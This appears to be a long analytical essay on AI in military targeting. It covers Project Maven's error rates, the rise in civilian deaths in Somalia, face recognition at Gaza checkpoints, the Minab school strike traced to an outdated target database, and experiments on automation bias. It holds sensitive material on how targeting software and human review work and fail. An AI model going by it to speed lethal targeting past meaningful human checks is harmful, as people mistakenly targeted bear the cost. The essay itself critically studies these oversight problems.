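Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and the Maven Smart System is a software platform that grew out of it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains how they fit together in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The programme's computer-vision models search drone video and satellite images for objects such as vehicles. The company Palantir builds the platform, which shows each detection inside a yellow box, alongside data from many other sources (179 at US Central Command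 in 2024). Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can then use the same screen to pick an object as a target, compare the aircraft or launchers that could hit it, and order the strike.

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes Maven as a decision support system. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) reports that in a 2020 exercise, a program scanned satellite pictures, proposed a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. So people act on Maven's labels, but it is less clear whether they see how uncertain a label is. The CSIS guide describes the box and the label but doesn't mention a confidence score.

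Palantir has since connected the platform to a large language model, which so far has been Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can question it in ordinary language, and a former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Claude may not stay on the platform. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by requiring its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging this requirement in court.

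A language model that summarises detections inherits their errors. The sentence "twelve launchers have moved to the village" reads the same whether all the boxes marked "launcher" are right or a quarter are wrong. No error rate for the language model is public. Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that officials were adding instructions to the prompt, such as to check that an answer doesn't escalate a conflict. Somebody assured her that this controls errors rather well, but she thinks it needs continual testing.

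### Sixty per cent against eighty-four

The most quoted figures come from an article that Manson published in Bloomberg in February 2024. She told Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that she had visited the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that developed the platform through its exercises, in about 2023 and received an unclassified demonstration. A summary on the news platform Nordot says that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 60% and 84% but applies them to "objects" in general. It adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

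Neither summary gives the number of test images or explains what the percentages count. If, as seems likely, Maven recognised 60% of the tanks it was shown, its miss rate was 40%, but its false alarm rate and precision are still unknown. Among 100 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles, software that finds 60 of the tanks has a precision of 86% if it wrongly flags one other vehicle in 1,000, but only 38% if it wrongly flags one in 100. Developers could also raise the 60% to 84% by lowering the cut-off for labelling something a tank, so the gap between Maven and the soldiers means little without the false alarm rates of both.

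The other published figures vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that an early algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week into the first combat trials in December 2017. Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*, puts the first generation's detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. Models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

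These are all cases of distribution shift, and accuracy fell about as steeply as in the Air Force's missile test, where it dropped to about 25%. The models may well have improved since. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and that the developers quickly worked with them to improve it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's computer-vision work in 2022, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed" human detection. That claim is too general to help an officer decide how far to trust a box on the screen, because it could be true of tanks in a desert but not of tanks in snow.

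### Somalia after Maven arrived

Test accuracy doesn't settle whether strikes kill fewer civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looked at outcomes instead. The Intercept published this investigation in November 2026 together with Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths from air strikes. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), says that Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. The investigation compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the last row follows:

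| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the higher toll per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, but this could easily be chance, since a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

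Looser rules for strikes are an obvious alternative explanation. *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, from The War Horse, reports that before 2017 American forces had to certify a target's identity and ensure that bystanders would not be harmed. According to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026), the first Trump administration lowered the threshold for strikes in 2017, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and accepted less certainty about civilian casualties. Each of those changes could increase strikes and civilian deaths without any software. The surge also seems to have begun before Maven arrived. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, gives 19 strikes for 2016. If the two counts use the same definition, most of the 64 "before" strikes took place in 2017, the year the rules changed.

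The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only incidents with fair reporting or American confirmation. The new investigation's minimum is 104 for four years alone, so presumably either it includes weaker reports or Airwars has revised its records. The US military has confirmed five deaths. An armed force that accepts so few of the reported deaths will have few corrected labels for improving its software.

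The Intercept acknowledges the change of rules and says that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It fairly claims that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm, but the figures don't show that Maven increased harm either. They do suggest that Maven could have increased harm by enabling more strikes, even if it made no more mistakes than people. If better software cut civilian deaths per strike by a quarter but helped the military carry out twice as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply contains no figures to support this.

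### Checkpoints and schools

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for people its users are looking for. It reports a match when the similarity score exceeds a cut-off. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that Israeli forces were using such software in Gaza, including at checkpoints on roads that Palestinians used to flee the fighting. The software came from the Israeli company Corsight, and soldiers supplemented it with Google Photos. Nobody gave an error rate, but one officer said the software had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, and others said it struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces.

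The newspaper's main case was Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet. Three intelligence officers said that cameras had identified him at a checkpoint in November 2023 and that a program had found him on a list of wanted people. Soldiers detained and interrogated him, and released him two days later. He denied any connection with Hamas. On this account, the software may well have matched his face correctly, and the mistake was in the list. Better face recognition would then only have identified him more reliably. It isn't publicly known whether the soldiers who stopped him saw a similarity score, but even a very high score would not have shown whether he belonged on the list.

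As with SKYNET's phones, even a low false match rate can leave most matches wrong when few of the people scanned are wanted. In a large 2019 test, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many programs' false match rates varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between demographic groups. Nobody has published such a comparison for the software used in Gaza.

A false alarm at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, is better documented. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert software that searches security-camera video for guns raised an alert about a student, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School. The object it flagged was apparently his crumpled crisp packet. According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, apparently unaware of this, reported the alert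 to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police then handcuffed and searched Allen.

Omnilert said afterwards that the process had "functioned as intended", since the software is meant to raise an alert that people then check. The people who checked the alert correctly cancelled it within minutes, but the cancellation didn't reach the armed officers. Public accounts don't show whether the alert included a confidence score. A low score might have made the principal hesitate, but the cancellation was a much clearer sign of doubt than any score, and it made no difference.

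A 2024 police trial in the New York subway gives a rough idea of how often false alarms happen with a different kind of detector, a walk-through scanner that uses electromagnetic sensors instead of cameras. According to the Associated Press, police scanned 2,749 passengers, got 118 false alarms, and found 12 knives and no guns. The false alarm rate was about 4%, but only 12 of the 130 alarms were for a weapon of any kind, a precision of 9%. False alarms inconvenience people when police respond by searching their bags, but put them in danger when officers arrive with guns drawn.

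### Compared with what?

People make these mistakes too. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties in American operations and co-wrote CNA's report on using AI to reduce them, argues that many civilians die because soldiers mistake them for fighters. Airwars recounts that an American strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians after the military mistook an aid worker, Zemari Ahmedi, for an Islamic State militant. Lewis argues that software could prevent some of these deaths, and that people who reject it because it makes errors are ignoring the human errors it would replace.

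Misidentification covers several kinds of mistake. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, says that failures to identify civilians in night strikes on homes contributed to many deaths. Software that recognises objects in overhead video can't detect a family asleep under a roof, although it might have counted them as they went in. It also doesn't correct outdated records, such as those behind the Minab school strike in Iran.

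The 84% and 60% figures are unusual because they include people, but their meaning depends heavily on how people and software share the work. The table assumes that 1,000 tanks are spread evenly through a large set of images and that both percentages are shares of tanks found. It also assumes that people and software make mistakes independently, and that analysts recognise 84% of the tanks the software flags.

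| How the search works | Tanks found |
|---|---|
| Analysts search every image | 840 |
| Analysts have time for only a tenth of the images | 84 |
| Software searches every image and analysts check its flags | 504 |
| Both search every image separately, and either may report a tank | 936 |

Analysts alone do better than analysts who only check flags, if they have time to look at everything. They usually don't. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. With a tenth of the images, the analysts find 84 tanks, and even software that recognises only 30% of tanks in snow would lead them to 252, provided they can still recognise 84% of what it flags. (Neither summary of the Bloomberg article gives the soldiers' own accuracy in snow, so nobody can tell from them whether the gap between people and software widened there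 or both got worse together.)

This is strong evidence for using such software to search, but much weaker evidence for trusting its labels, because the table counts only the tanks found and leaves out the buses and tractors mistaken for tanks. A fair test would give people and software the same images and time limit, and count both missed tanks and false alarms. It should also test them together, since analysts who check the software's flags may catch most false alarms or approve nearly all of them.

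### What is not public

No public figures show how well calibrated Maven is or how often it abstains. The scattered figures for deserts, jungle and snow come from different models and years. Error rates by population are also unpublished, which would matter if, for instance, software trained on one country's fighters more often mistook another country's herdsmen for fighters. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, complained that the government won't say whether these systems "work at all".

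Probasco reasonably left out the details of the Maven Smart System, because American forces were still using it and an enemy who knew which terrain or camouflage defeated the software would exploit that. But publishing an overall false alarm rate would give an enemy little help, and inspectors or legislators could examine the other details in confidence.

Disclosing which strikes used AI would probably reveal even less, at least years later. Maven's part in a 2019 strike near Barisha, in Syria, became public only through Manson's book. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike. The Pentagon can evidently find out in some cases. After an American strike in February 2024 killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, US Central Command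 told Airwars that an investigation had found no indication that AI was used in the targeting. If the Pentagon recorded whether AI was used for every strike, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country and under the same rules, which isn't possible with the Somalia figures.

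## Outdated target data: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building was on a target list because an American database still described it as a military site, which it had once been. Nobody has reported that a classifier mistook an image of the school for a naval base.

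### A school beside a base

The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website and was active on social media, Military Times reports.

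Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Military Times gives 168 as the total number of dead, so some of the variation may come from confusing the number of children killed with the total. The U.S. government had not confirmed any of these figures when Fox News published *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* in March.

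### Official findings and press accounts

The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that carried out the strike, would lead an investigation. Nearly everything known about its findings comes from unnamed officials. *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali) cited two of them as saying that American forces were probably responsible. Within days, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reported that Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated information.

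Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the general's findings reached Central Command in April. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. Cohen's sources also said that commanders had never ordered the in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a noteworthy strike, though another official said the investigation was meant to replace that review.

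In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described the Pentagon's report as nearly complete. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026) wrote that the causes had still not been named. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it.

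A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that American forces had not done everything feasible to check whether the building was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. The Pentagon's report remains secret, and the mission's conclusion does not establish which person or system failed.

### How the record stayed wrong

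American forces develop targets from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In 2020, Congress's audit office warned of long-standing deficiencies.

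In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several times over the years, but none updated its entry.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, adds that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had stood for about three years and the play area for two, so it should already have shown a school. The description attached to the image was more seriously outdated, and a newer photograph would have helped only if somebody had used it to question that description.

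*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that the target-development platform displayed alerts that old records needed to be re-verified. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later. According to a Bulgarian summary of the same report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could be added to the strike list. CNN's sources said that commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency".

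This kind of alert marks a record as old but gives no estimate of how likely the record is to be wrong, and here it apparently did not refer to the analyst's note. If most of a list carries the same alert, it also does little to help a commander decide which sites to check first.

### What seven years do to a record

Suppose, with an invented rate, that 3% of military sites change use each year. If a record was right when somebody made it, the chance that it is wrong n years later is 1 − 0.97ⁿ:

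| Age of record | Chance that it is now wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% |
| 7 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 26% |
| 13 years | 33% |

Most military sites that changed use would not become schools, and some would become warehouses or stand empty. The real rate of change must also vary by site, since a building at the edge of a town is easier to convert than a missile silo.

Suppose that seven years ago an analyst was justifiably 98% sure that a building was military. Software that treats the record as current would still use 98%, but the real chance that the building is still military is 0.98 × 0.81, or about 79%. If a wrong strike counts as 20 missed threats, the earlier cut-off of 95% would allow a strike at 98% but not at 79%.

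Calibrating the software against the same database would not solve this, because the test data would contain the same outdated entries. The developers would have to check a random sample of old records against current evidence. If 38 of 200 seven-year-old records were wrong, that would imply that about 3% of records go out of date each year.

The missing note could have mattered more than the record's age. If analysts wrote such notes for half the sites that had changed use and, by mistake, for 2% of those that hadn't, a seven-year-old record would have an 86% chance of being wrong with a note and an 11% chance without one. Connecting the two systems would have made the Minab record look much less reliable and most others somewhat more reliable.

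### Whether software chose the school

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. It had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades, so software probably did not discover it.

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, with its old classification, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. They didn't explain how much of the recommendation came from the software and how much from the people using it.

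The role of Claude, the language model connected to Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number American forces hit in the first 24 hours, so The Decoder may be attributing the whole list to Claude. Military Times says that Claude ranked targets and that Maven's software generated hundreds of coordinates. Neither account links Claude to the school.

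The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Perhaps staff who saw no warning in Maven assumed that the record was sound, while the alert was in another system. No public account establishes whether the database's alerts appeared in Maven.

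### An old database or a fast war

Albergotti argues that people and their database were to blame, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images would have revealed the school. He is right that the error predated the software. According to TRT World, after the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin. But whether AI would avoid the mistake depends on the information it is given. A program that searches the web might well find the school, while one that ranks entries in a database would repeat the error.

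Critics emphasize speed more. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, over 3,000 in the first days and 13,000 in the first weeks. Staff in past conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven reduced much of that work to minutes. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September hearing warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

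The officials' account supports both explanations. The outdated entry put the school on the target list, and haste helped keep it there. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault, but without Maven the staff might have had to propose fewer targets or start later.

Checking the sites may not have taken long. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare one fixed site with a current photograph and a public map, 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one ten-hour day. The half-hour is a guess, and a doubtful site would take longer, but the planners of a campaign against known buildings could very likely have spared a few days for this.

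Hegseth's cuts had also reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials were unsure whether such a review would have raised questions. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it for this strike, although a former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

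### Expiry dates, change detection and public maps

A database could suspend a record after a fixed time until somebody re-verifies it. If 3% of records become wrong each year, a record's chance of being wrong reaches 1% about four months after it is verified and 5% after about 20 months. For 13,000 fixed sites, staying within the 5% limit would take about 21 checks a day, and staying within the 1% limit would take 108.

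An expiry date works only if commanders can't dismiss it, as they reportedly dismissed the alerts. It also gives analysts a reason to renew records in bulk. Reviewers had looked at the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, and if each review had reset the expiry date, the record would have appeared current.

Software that compares satellite images could look for new walls, entrances and playgrounds. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would normally request such a comparison only after noticing an anomaly themselves. Running it on every site would be safer, but the older image has to date from when somebody classified the site. Comparing a 2019 picture of the Minab school with one from 2026 would have missed the fence, because it appears in both.

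Construction on ordinary bases would cause many false alarms. At the invented rate, 192 of 1,000 seven-year-old records would be wrong. If the software flagged 90% of those sites and 30% of the rest, it would produce about 415 flags, of which 173 would be correct. The list would help analysts, but the software would miss about 19 changed sites. Overhead images also can't show changes indoors, such as displaced families moving into a barracks.

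Checking targets against Google Maps or business listings would probably have revealed this school. Public maps are incomplete, so a school's absence from a map is poor evidence that no school is there. An enemy could also add false schools to protect real bases. Analysts should therefore recheck a target when a map shows a school there. If the entry is false, they will usually lose only the time the recheck takes.

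After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed. Some staff had relied on Maven for this check before the function existed, and they will presumably rely on it more now, so commanders most need to know how often the function misses anomalies.

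## What human reviewers do with a machine's recommendation

Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because a machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. Central Command staff made an error of omission if they took the lack of a warning in Maven to mean that the Minab record was sound. Approving a strike on a tractor that software has labelled a tank would be an error of commission. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

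*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example of aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Admiral Crowe's account contradicts this, because it says that people had to identify the aircraft and Aegis did not do it for them. The crew's mistake about the aircraft's altitude may have come from the mix-up of track numbers rather than from distrust of the machine.

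### When a reviewer should give way

A reviewer who follows a machine isn't necessarily biased. Suppose that an object is equally likely to be a tank or a tractor, and that the reviewer and the machine make mistakes independently. Let a be the reviewer's chance of being right and r the machine's, whichever the object is. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

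r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + a(1 − r)]

If a reviewer is right 70% of the time about whether someone is a threat, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the machine is right in 79% of the cases where they disagree, so she should accept its answer. If snow cuts the machine's accuracy to 60% and leaves hers unchanged, it is right in only 39% of those cases, and she should keep her own answer. She therefore needs to know how accurate the machine is in today's conditions, which she can't learn from an overall accuracy figure.

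The formula also shows why she needs independent evidence. If she relies on the same blurred image or mistaken file as the software, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and her agreement adds little. She also needs time to examine her evidence, and the authority to stop the strike if that evidence contradicts the recommendation. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Katrina Manson recalls that before the Belgrade embassy bombing somebody rightly became worried about the target and tried to phone, but couldn't reach anyone in time.

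### Friend or enemy aircraft

In the largest experiment on this subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more. In each, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

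People changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The rates alone don't prove this, because a changed answer can be a correction.

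The experiment also varied the adviser's apparent reliability. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others read that it was still in testing. When the adviser was an algorithm, the more favorable description raised the rate at which people switched by less than two percentage points. This description could not have improved their decisions, because the advice was apparently just as likely to be wrong under either one. It also gave no indication of how uncertain the advice was about a particular aircraft.

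In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. (The paper also gives 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the trials, including those in which the algorithm was right.)

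The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure looks inflated. If 702 people each had five easier rounds and received an algorithm's advice in 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 such trials, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. People who were already right and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The study is decent evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead, but poor evidence about aversion to algorithms.

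This may be partly because the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't recognise the aircraft has no basis for questioning the advice. The two groups still responded differently to the advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, so military training may have helped too, though the researchers say they can't prove it. The public had also taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

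Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as "extensively" tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible in general, but here too the description was apparently unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it did not make the cadets more accurate.

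### Random advice about whom to kill

People deferred to the machine far more often in a study that made its advice harder to check. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

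| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Share of answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |

The robot's script included a warning that it could make mistakes, but participants in the second experiment still rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Since they believed the robot was more capable, it was reasonable for them to reverse their answers. The belief was wrong, but they got no feedback that could have corrected it. Crews who strike from a distance may be in a similar position if nobody finds out who was in the building.

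The robot displayed no confidence level, so the study can't show whether one would have helped. But participants became about 16 percentage points more confident in their own judgment when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people sorting news articles with a language model's help, likewise found that people's confidence rose whether or not the model was right. When an analyst tells a commander she is "now very sure", the only reason may be that the software agreed with her.

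### Doubt on the display

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) describes an experiment in which soldiers used a display designed to show uncertainty. The researchers recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed the results of 29. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards each soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two. The soldier had to decide which side the figure was on while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

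Simulated software drew a box around the figure. In two of the three conditions, it also displayed a threat estimate, either as a bar or as a row of ten dots. It filled more dots when the figure was more likely to be an enemy. The display updated ten times a second, and the estimate became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached.

There was little evidence that the dots or the bar, which were meant to convey doubt, reduced errors. Worryingly, both seemed to make the soldiers less cautious about calling someone an enemy. With the plain box and an unblended camouflage pattern, 18% of their "enemy" answers about distant figures were wrong, compared with 38% of their "friendly" answers, apparently because they were reluctant to call someone an enemy unless they were fairly sure. With the dots, the two error rates were 33% and 37%, and the bar had a similar effect. The size of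 the change is very uncertain because the intervals are wide (6% to 34% for the 18%, and 20% to 47% for the 33%).

Speed may partly explain this. The researchers awarded points to encourage quick decisions, and soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when a figure that started far away was still distant and the estimate was near its least reliable. A soldier who waits for the dots to settle gets better advice but, in combat, risks being shot.

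Holbrook's participants showed a similar reluctance. They were less likely to reverse their answer if they had first identified civilians. In the lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people wrongly rejected the software's confident accusations even though they saw its overall accuracy and its confidence in each case. In targeting, such aversion would save some civilians and let some fighters escape.

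Distrusting a machine's advice can also make people less accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that their AI adviser had been right about 76% of the time. They could have come close to that by always copying it, but they were right only 49.8% of the time. When explanations were added, their accuracy was 48.8%.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment, designed in consultation with Australia's defence department, in which people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. They used the advice more accurately when they could see how the software had reached it, but information about its confidence made no such difference. An explanation may help because it gives the reviewer something to check, such as whether the software has the right fuel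 consumption, whereas a confidence figure such as 80% does not.

None of these studies found that showing a machine's confidence improved decisions about threats, but that doesn't prove it never can. In both aircraft studies, the "confidence" shown was only a description of past testing, and Holbrook's robot displayed no confidence information. A better experiment would give trained crews a confidence score for each object, calibrated in the conditions they face, and compare their errors with and without the score.

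### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson's account from the field describes behaviour closer to automation bias than anything the cadets did. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the software had flagged them. The account covers only one man and doesn't include how many of the targets were wrong. If nearly all were right, his clicking was efficient, but he had no way of knowing whether they were.

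Reports differ on what the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day measures. GZERO Media describes targets that Maven could "process", while The Verge describes targets hit and puts the figure before Maven at under 100 a day. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which summarises an excerpt from Manson's book, also describes targets hit and attributes the 5,000 figure to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

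"Process" is more plausible. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reports 11,000 targets struck in Iran by the 32nd day, or about 320 a day after the first day's 1,000. The 5,000 may be a capacity nobody has needed yet.

The time available for each target depends on how many people check them:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each works / targets

Kahn and colleagues mention that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The table assumes that all the reviewers spend ten hours a day checking targets and do no other work. The rate in the last row comes from an Army Times headline, "This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets".

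| Rate | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 12 minutes | 1 hour |
| 5,000 targets a day | 2.4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 targets an hour | 72 seconds | 6 minutes |

These figures are upper limits because staff also choose weapons, talk to pilots and take meal breaks. Still, 72 seconds is longer than the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably incorrect. An army would need 250 reviewers to spend half an hour on each of 5,000 targets.

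Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has made a more extreme claim. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working ten hours a day without a break, that person would have had about four minutes per target. The 2003 planners, working the same hours, would have spent at least 90 hours per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and much of the earlier work was probably unnecessary paperwork, but some of it was checking.

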